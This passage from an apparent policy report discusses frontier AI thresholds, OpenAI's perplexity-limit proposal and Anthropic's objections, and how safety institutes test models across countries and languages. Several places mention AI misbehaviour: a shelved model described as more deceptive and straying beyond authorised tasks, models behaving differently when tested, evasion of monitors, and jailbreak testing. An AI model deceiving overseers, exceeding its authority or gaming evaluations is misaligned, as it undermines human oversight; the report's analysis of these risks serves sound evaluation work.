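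A capability test measures the danger directly. The AI Act allows for this on both sides of its 10²⁵ threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The drawback is circularity, because someone has to test a model to find out whether testing is required. A short screening test mostly avoids this problem, but it needs new questions as models learn to answer all the old ones.

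The United States has chosen a classified capability test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to build a benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, the agencies also decide the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

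A developer can ask the agencies whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom it can choose together with the agencies. An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that the order contains no mandatory safety tests and leaves the release date to the developer. TechTarget questions how voluntary this will be for companies that want federal contracts.

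There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a public hacking benchmark would show attackers which skills matter and let developers train for the test. But WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that developers have little ability to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the order defines no standard. The agencies also have no deadline for replying. Secrecy is an even bigger problem for other governments, which can't adopt a threshold they aren't allowed to read. The benchmark also measures only cyber skills, so a model that was highly capable with pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

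For a common baseline, a combination of these would work better than any one alone. Developers would run a short screening test, with published scoring, on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and on any model distilled or fine-tuned from one already covered. The full duties would apply to models that scored above a set level. A capable model built from scratch with less compute would still be missed unless a regulator could bring it under the rules, as in the EU.

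### How developers word their danger levels

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. The leading developers publish theirs in safety frameworks, which they revise often. The table below paraphrases the versions in force in late 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Where a framework has several levels for a risk, the table gives the lowest level that requires stronger safeguards.

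| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Meaningful help to novices in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and deploying a weapon | Enough help to attackers with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | No formal threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
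| AI research | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Substantially accelerating AI progress beyond historical rates |
| Loss of control | A research topic with no formal threshold | No separate threshold | Enough awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control |

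The EU Code doesn't settle these differences. It treats the automation of AI research as a capability that can contribute to the risks it lists. For each of those risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model hasn't reached. Each developer chooses where to set the tiers, so two companies could comply fully with the Code and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

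A hypothetical trial shows how this could happen with biological weapons. Science graduates with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that stands in for growing a pathogen. They complete 20% of the steps with only the tools of 2021, 40% with today's search engines and free chatbots, and 50% with the new model. The model gives good advice on growing the organism but none on releasing it.

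Under OpenAI's wording, the model has probably crossed the threshold, because the rise from the 2021 baseline is from 20% to 50% and the model only has to help create the threat. Under Anthropic's wording it probably hasn't, because the model must help people deploy the weapon as well as make it. Applying Google's wording requires estimates of how many people would attempt such an attack and how many would die, which the trial can't provide. The biological testing clause compares the model with a search engine, and by that measure the model adds about ten points.

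If testers always compare a new model with the previous one, each model can add a little help without any of them ever crossing the threshold. Comparing every model with a fixed year, 2021, prevents this, although people today can also use other chatbots. A baseline should report both comparisons, which requires only an extra group of volunteers.

Thresholds also need a rule for doubtful cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger biological safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model had reached the threshold, so a baseline that required safeguards only after proof would have required less than both companies did. It is better to word the baseline so that safeguards are required when a developer cannot rule out that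 its model has reached the threshold.

### Acting on a forecast

The AI-research threshold concerns the possibility that AI will speed up its own development so much that people can't oversee it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Both findings can be right, because a model may make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Such a model could cross a threshold for acceleration but not one for automation.

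Anthropic's current policy sets its threshold by acceleration, and it applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and not on what it had observed from current ones. (METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.)

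It makes sense to count expected acceleration because safeguards take months to build, and a developer that waits for the acceleration to show up in its records may be too late to control it. But nobody can check an expectation the way an outsider can check a record of past progress. A less careful company with the same evidence could expect less acceleration, and a company whose rule counted only observed progress could truthfully say that it had not crossed its threshold.

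A baseline could keep the early trigger and make it easier to check by requiring each developer to publish a dated forecast of its own rate of progress. Anyone could later see whether the developer had been underestimating. A developer could still publish one conveniently low forecast, but a series of them would be embarrassing.

### When the problem is behaviour

In late September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the newspaper, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

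This is the more encouraging of the two cases, because a developer gave up a planned release over a test result. It also exposes a gap in the table above, where most of the thresholds concern capabilities, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over how it tended to behave. A model that ignores its limits may be more dangerous than a more capable one that keeps to them, so a baseline made only of capability thresholds could have allowed Astra's release.

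Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far short the model fell, or whether another company would have released it. A common threshold for behaviour would need a number, such as a limit on how often a model exceeds its authority in a fixed set of tasks. It would also have to account for models that behave better when they recognise a test.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes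 that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

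Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect one would score 1. Researchers usually report the average negative logarithm, here 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

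OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI companies do harnesses an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so they should track how well it predicts. OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under a limit, laboratories would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

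Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting operations. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss even when compute stays the same, so perplexity reflects the kind of progress that McCandlish described. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, makes this point and calls perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

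### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. The main problem is that loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well.

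Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the capability scores below together with the losses. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
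| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss therefore indicates that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

Kaplan also argues that laboratories would respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models, which could be less safe. Laboratories could also use a pause to find better ways to train, according to Anthropic's post as cited in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The measure is also easy to game. For example, a laboratory approaching a limit based on source code could keep some code out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards.

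Losses reported by different laboratories can't be compared directly, because each laboratory measures loss on its own text and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 8. A model that splits the passage into four tokens has a loss of 2, while one that splits it into eight has a loss of 1. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but laboratories would still need to share a test text that none of them had trained on. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.

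Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier for such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a limit that laboratories honoured could slow progress substantially, but by no more than half.

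OpenAI had published no answer to Kaplan by 5 December. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (财联社, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that it has discussed the pace of frontier model development with OpenAI. Pachocki's proposal already meets part of Kaplan's objection because, as Kaplan describes it, the proposal would base limits on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan names three: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check the figures.

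Kaplan has the stronger argument about stopping points. Loss could still be used for the cruder purpose of deciding when a developer must test again. A baseline could require new danger tests whenever the loss of a company's model fell 0.02 below that of its last fully tested model, which would avoid comparing figures from different laboratories. The 0.02 figure is only illustrative. o3 would not have triggered this rule, so the screening test would still have to catch gains from reinforcement learning.

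The two companies are closest on monitoring. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Kaplan wants to test whether models can evade monitors. Neither company has proposed a pass mark.

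## Running the same test in different countries

A pass mark is only fair if a model gets the same score wherever people test it. Suppose governments agree to hold back any model that completes more than half of a set of 40 hacking tasks. A laboratory in Ottawa runs the tasks on a model and reports 40%, while a laboratory in Seoul runs them on the same model and reports 55%. Canada would allow the release and South Korea would not, even if neither laboratory made a mistake. They may have given the model different instructions or graded its work differently, or the gap may be due to chance.

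The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has worked on this problem since November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. The UK became coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network has published three joint exercises, all under its old name.

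### Three laboratories and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model whose training compute was worked out above. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

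The teams shared their code and read one another's logs. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its working. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no marks, even if its working is correct. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, about six points above its original score, and that difference was unrelated to the model's ability at maths. The British and American scores stayed 1.6 points apart, which is about 21 of the test's 1,319 questions.

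SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Here the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The same model scored more than nine points higher in the American team's test than in the British one because the American team had spent longer improving its prompt. Nobody made an error this time. Under a law with a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed on the American result and failed on the British one.

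Only the US ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team gave the model examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may explain some of the gap.

### What a shared protocol has to fix

The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July. It covers most of the choices that Ottawa and Seoul would have to agree on or at least record.

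| Setting | What to agree on | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which company runs it | Some providers run a compressed copy or accept less text |
| Prompts | The wording and any worked examples | Better instructions usually help |
| Temperature | Its value, and any other limits on random choice | High values make some models erratic |
| Attempts | How many per task, and how to combine them | The best of ten looks far better than the average |
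| Tools | Which programs an agent can use | An agent without a tool may fail or use more tokens |
| Token budget | The most text a model can process per attempt | A low limit cuts off unfinished work |
| Safeguards | On or off | A refusal can look like inability |
| Scoring | Who or what grades the answers, and by which rules | Graders disagree about borderline answers |
| Elicitation | How hard testers try to bring out the model's full ability | Careful testers find abilities that others miss |

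Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The model gives each possible token a score *z* and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If one of two possible tokens scores a point higher, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, NAAIMES warns, answers can vary from run to run because of how a provider's computers group requests together.

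The number of attempts matters even more if one success is enough. If a model has a chance *p* of completing a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts raise this to 89%. The 89% matters to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 20% matters to a business that needs the task done the first time. Both scores are valid, so the protocol has to specify which one to report.

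Elicitation is the hardest setting to standardise. NAAIMES recommends that laboratories always grade by the same rules, but it allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Tests against a danger threshold have that aim, so Ottawa and Seoul would do better to agree on effort, such as 200 staff hours and a fixed computing budget, than on the wording of every prompt. They would also have to tune their prompts on practice tasks that don't count towards the result, to avoid fitting the prompts to the test.

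### Ten languages and an automated judge

The Network presented its second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or copying protected work, and others were attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards (jailbreaking). Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups.

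Testing two models in ten languages could produce almost 14,000 answers, too many for most institutes to read at every release. So a third model also graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili (Swahili).

The judge made the most mistakes on answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what such a test requires and suggested asking a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human graders thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

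The human graders were also an imperfect standard. Some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again, and most languages had few graders. Translation also caused problems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the Canadian graders were judging a request that a model had no reason to refuse.

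### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, and the Network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. One half of the exercise is close to the example of Ottawa and Seoul. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office had two open models, labelled E and F, attempt hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. They used 40 professional-level puzzles from a test called Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode.

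The standard set-up was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test made the biggest difference by far, since both models solved more than half of Intercode and about a tenth or less of Cybench. Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect in the main statistical analysis, and only on one model. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F hardly changed. Model F's set-up also stopped it from choosing very unlikely tokens, which probably protected it. (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes the fall to Model F, apparently by mistake.)

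Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly because it kept repeating itself. That result can't be assumed to hold for today's agents, which can work productively for much longer. The Network's guidance cites later work by the UK institute in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

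Removing a tool affected scores less than one might expect, because the agents found ways around it, such as running Python through the command line. But these workarounds used more tokens. On Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many without its Python tool, and Model F used 120 times as many. With a lower token limit, a missing tool could easily have turned successes into failures.

Seah and colleagues also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed connections, in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. One puzzle told the agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Average scores don't reveal these faults, so somebody has to read the transcripts to find them.

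In the other half of the exercise, Singapore tested two different models on fraud and on leaking private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A model passed a task by behaving safely. Across the languages, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. The failures include both unsafe behavior and incompetence, because an agent could also fail some harmless tasks by using its tools badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A baseline would need to score the two kinds of failure separately.

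Automated judges did worse here than in Paris. The two judges disagreed with human graders on 23% and 28% of cases on average, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, some judges passed it because it hadn't finished, but human graders failed it for starting. Kiswahili had been one of the judge's better languages in the Paris test of chatbot answers, so a judge that works on those answers still needs to be checked separately before anyone uses it on agents.

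People can correct an automated judge's pass rate by grading a sample of the answers. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 Telugu answers. Telugu speakers grade a random 200 of them and pass 70%, while the judge passed 80% of the same 200. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 80% + (70% − 80%) = 70%. NAAIMES suggests a method of this kind, called prediction-powered inference. It spares the human graders most of the reading, but the estimate is still uncertain because it depends on a sample of 200.

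### When a gap is only luck

Even with identical settings, Ottawa and Seoul would not get exactly the same score. If the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the 95% margin of error on a score is about

1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks. For 40 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the margin is about 15 points either way. To bring it down to 5 points, a laboratory needs

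*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 tasks

which is almost ten times as many.

A comparison between two scores includes the error in both. For 40% and 55%, the margin on the difference is

1.96 × √( 0.40 × 0.60 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 40 ) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points. The gap is only 15 points, so the scores are compatible with there being no real difference.

This calculation treats the laboratories as if each had drawn its own 40 tasks. But they used the same ones, so neither had an easier set, and they can learn more by comparing results task by task. The model passed 16 tasks in Ottawa and 22 in Seoul. Here are two ways that could have happened:

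| Result | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in both cities | 16 | 8 |
| Passed only in Seoul | 6 | 14 |
| Passed only in Ottawa | 0 | 8 |
| Failed in both cities | 18 | 10 |

If the two procedures were equivalent, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either city. In case A, all six disagreements favour Seoul. All six would favour the same city by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶), so the teams should look for a difference in procedure, such as the limit on working that they found in the pilot. In case B, the disagreements split 14 to 8. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 29% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the laboratories differ. The headline scores are the same in both cases, which is a strong reason to publish results for each task.

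Repeating every task ten times reduces uncertainty less than the formula suggests. Each laboratory would have 400 results, for which the formula gives a margin of 5 points, but that would be right only if every task were equally hard. If the model always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest, the repeats would add nothing and the margin would still be 15 points. Intercode fell between these two cases, with Model E having mixed results on 39 of the 79 tasks and Model F on 45. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell little after about five attempts. Beyond that, money is better spent on new tasks than on more repeats.

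The gap matters less if doubtful results count as over the threshold, as suggested above. Canada then couldn't clear the model on Ottawa's score of 40%, because the margin of error runs from about 25% to 55%. Canada and South Korea would reach the same decision from different scores. The developer could still clear its model by paying for a larger test, which seems reasonable to ask.

### Which languages count

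Costa Rica's Paula Bogantes Zamora told the Geneva session on safety that models often perform less safely in languages with little digital text, and asked for multilingual testing methods before the 2027 Dialogue. The joint exercises only partly support her claim. In Paris, safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English, and English did worse than other languages on privacy. The agent tests showed no consistent pattern. The clearest weakness was jailbreaking, where at least one model handled only about half the prompts acceptably in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili. Japanese and Korean are widely used, so the problem isn't limited to small languages.

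For misuse, the weakest language matters more than the average across languages, because an attacker can choose whichever language works best and translate the answer. If every attempt under the biological testing clause is in English, the result is very weak evidence of how the model behaves in Telugu. With little extra effort, testers could spread some of the attempts over many languages and then concentrate on the weakest.

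Latvia's delegate told the same session that leading models are falling further behind in less-used languages than in dominant ones, and that using AI in a small language can take several times as many tokens, according to the UN's *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI*, an automatic transcript. A test protocol with a token budget that is generous in English could therefore cut a model off halfway through the same task in Latvian. The delegate also described filtering out millions of articles from a disinformation network while collecting training data for a European model, with no channel for warning anyone else.

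Latvia proposed three priorities:

- shared evaluation methods and open benchmarks that reflect different languages and cultures
- minimum compatibility in how countries record the origin of training data and report incidents, including corrupted data
- help for every country to take part in testing as an equal partner

Developers can train on open benchmarks, so one compromise would be to publish the method and some sample questions, and let each country's institute keep the remaining questions, written in its own language, private.

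Even inside the Network, members are not yet equal partners. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, graded Kiswahili answers in Paris and wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada doing so either, so money can't be the whole explanation, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work. That seems right for a common baseline, because a country that has only graded answers may not be able to repeat a test when it doubts the result.

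### The guidance so far

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after the one in July 2025. In 2026 the Network has mostly produced written guidance. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, members agreed that testers should state their aim in advance, report uncertainty, consider different languages and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members didn't agree on how flexible a report template should be or on how much to reveal about tests for dangerous abilities.

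In its July guidance, NAAIMES advises testers to keep complete logs of what the model and any automated judge wrote, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. It also endorses preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their plan before they start. Testers in Ottawa and Seoul could use those records to trace most of their disagreements.

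NAAIMES's advice on tuning is harder to follow with small tests. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to improve prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. On Cybench that would leave 8 to 12 tasks, with a margin of error of around 30 percentage points. To keep 385 tasks for the final score, a laboratory would need between about 1,300 and 1,900 in total. A laboratory with plenty of tasks could tune on a much smaller share.

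The bigger limitation is the guidance's scope. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mainly of what a model knows or can work out, and leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people compared with a search engine. The biological testing clause relies on the last two, and the hacking example is an agent test, so the Network has not yet agreed on methods for the tests a frontier baseline would need most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agents will get particular attention next. It also summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding weapons data and details of successful jailbreaks.

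Much of the July document builds on American work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, wrote a draft, AI 800-2, on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026 and describes its practices as voluntary. A companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to estimate how hard each question is, which helps show whether a low score reflects a weak language model or hard questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains this approach. NIST (2026) says openly that the center will use the Network to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement.

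NIST has also begun testing models itself, which avoids differences between laboratories. In July 2026 it launched a program that runs submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will start with models that handle both images and text. Scores from a single laboratory using secret questions are very comparable, but other countries would have to trust them without seeing the questions.

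### China's benchmark

Chinese authorities have started work on a safety benchmark for AI models, covering problems such as data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), published on 13 July 2026, a week after the Dialogue opened. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, is probably at the centre of this work. It has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates and analyses Chinese writing on AI, compared three benchmarks in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* and judged CAICT's the most regularly updated.

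The academy's tests for 2026 cover areas including the security of coding models, AI features on smartphones, development platforms and automated tests of agents. Much of this concerns ordinary product safety and security. The tests of coding models and agents overlap most with a frontier baseline, so a comparison with the Network's methods could sensibly start with those.

There are already organisations that could arrange such a test. The academy belongs to CnAISDA, a network that Zhao describes as China's platform for cooperation with AI safety institutions abroad. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, co-hosted a workshop in Singapore for researchers and policy specialists from more than six countries. The participants thought formal testing standards might be premature, but saw promise in developing open sets of tests together.

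Repeating the 2024 pilot would be a modest start. The Chinese academy and one of the Network's institutes could each run the same public hacking test on the same open-weight model, then exchange code, logs and results for every task. Neither side would have to reveal secrets, and if their scores differed by 15 points, they could use the exchanged material to find out why.

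## Checking tests against what systems do in use

If the Chinese academy and its partner run that exchange and get the same result on every task, they will have shown that the test is repeatable, but both could still be wrong about what the model will do once people use it. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the testers may not have brought out its full abilities. The tasks may be a poor measure of the harm that governments worry about. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested.

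### Questions the model has already seen

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. It has 500 problems from public software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden checks. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026, for reasons it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

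One reason was contamination, meaning test material had got into the training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini could do this when given only a task's ID number. This could happen without anyone cheating, because developers train on public code and the answers were in it.

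Contamination is evident when a model uses information that the question doesn't give. In one problem, the hidden checks required a setting called "edit_only", which the description never mentioned. In its written working, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

The tests also had faults, which lowered scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not reliably solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and nobody could tell how much of it came from skill and how much from memorized answers.

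OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test sets, adding marker strings so developers can filter test material out of their training data, and using more privately written questions. Testers can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model scores 80% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, the 60% is the better estimate of its ability.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, contamination errs on the side of caution, because a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is. But contamination can make safeguards look stronger than they are, since a model trained on a published list of jailbreaks will refuse everything on the list and may still comply with a new one. The 3,000 attempts in the biological testing clause should therefore come from a set that developers can't see in advance.

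### Ability that testers fail to bring out

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that the testers didn't get it to succeed. Testers usually find out late that a model can do more than their tests showed, when another team or the public gets much better results from the same model.

Ordinary users often fail to get the best results a model can produce. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with eight sets of on-screen biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds did longer coding tasks. Novices who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a more skilled user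 could probably have got better results.

A developer that hopes to release a model has little reason to keep improving its test prompts after a reassuringly low score. It would help to give a second team, with no stake in the result, an agreed amount of time to improve them, and to add a safety margin. If a month of extra work by a second team typically adds ten points, a model that scores within ten points of a danger threshold should count as over it.

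### A trial in a real laboratory

Both of those problems arise even when the questions are good. But answering questions about biology isn't the same as doing biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on the difference, from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran from June to August 2025.

The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory and no human guidance. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy in place of a dangerous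 one.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

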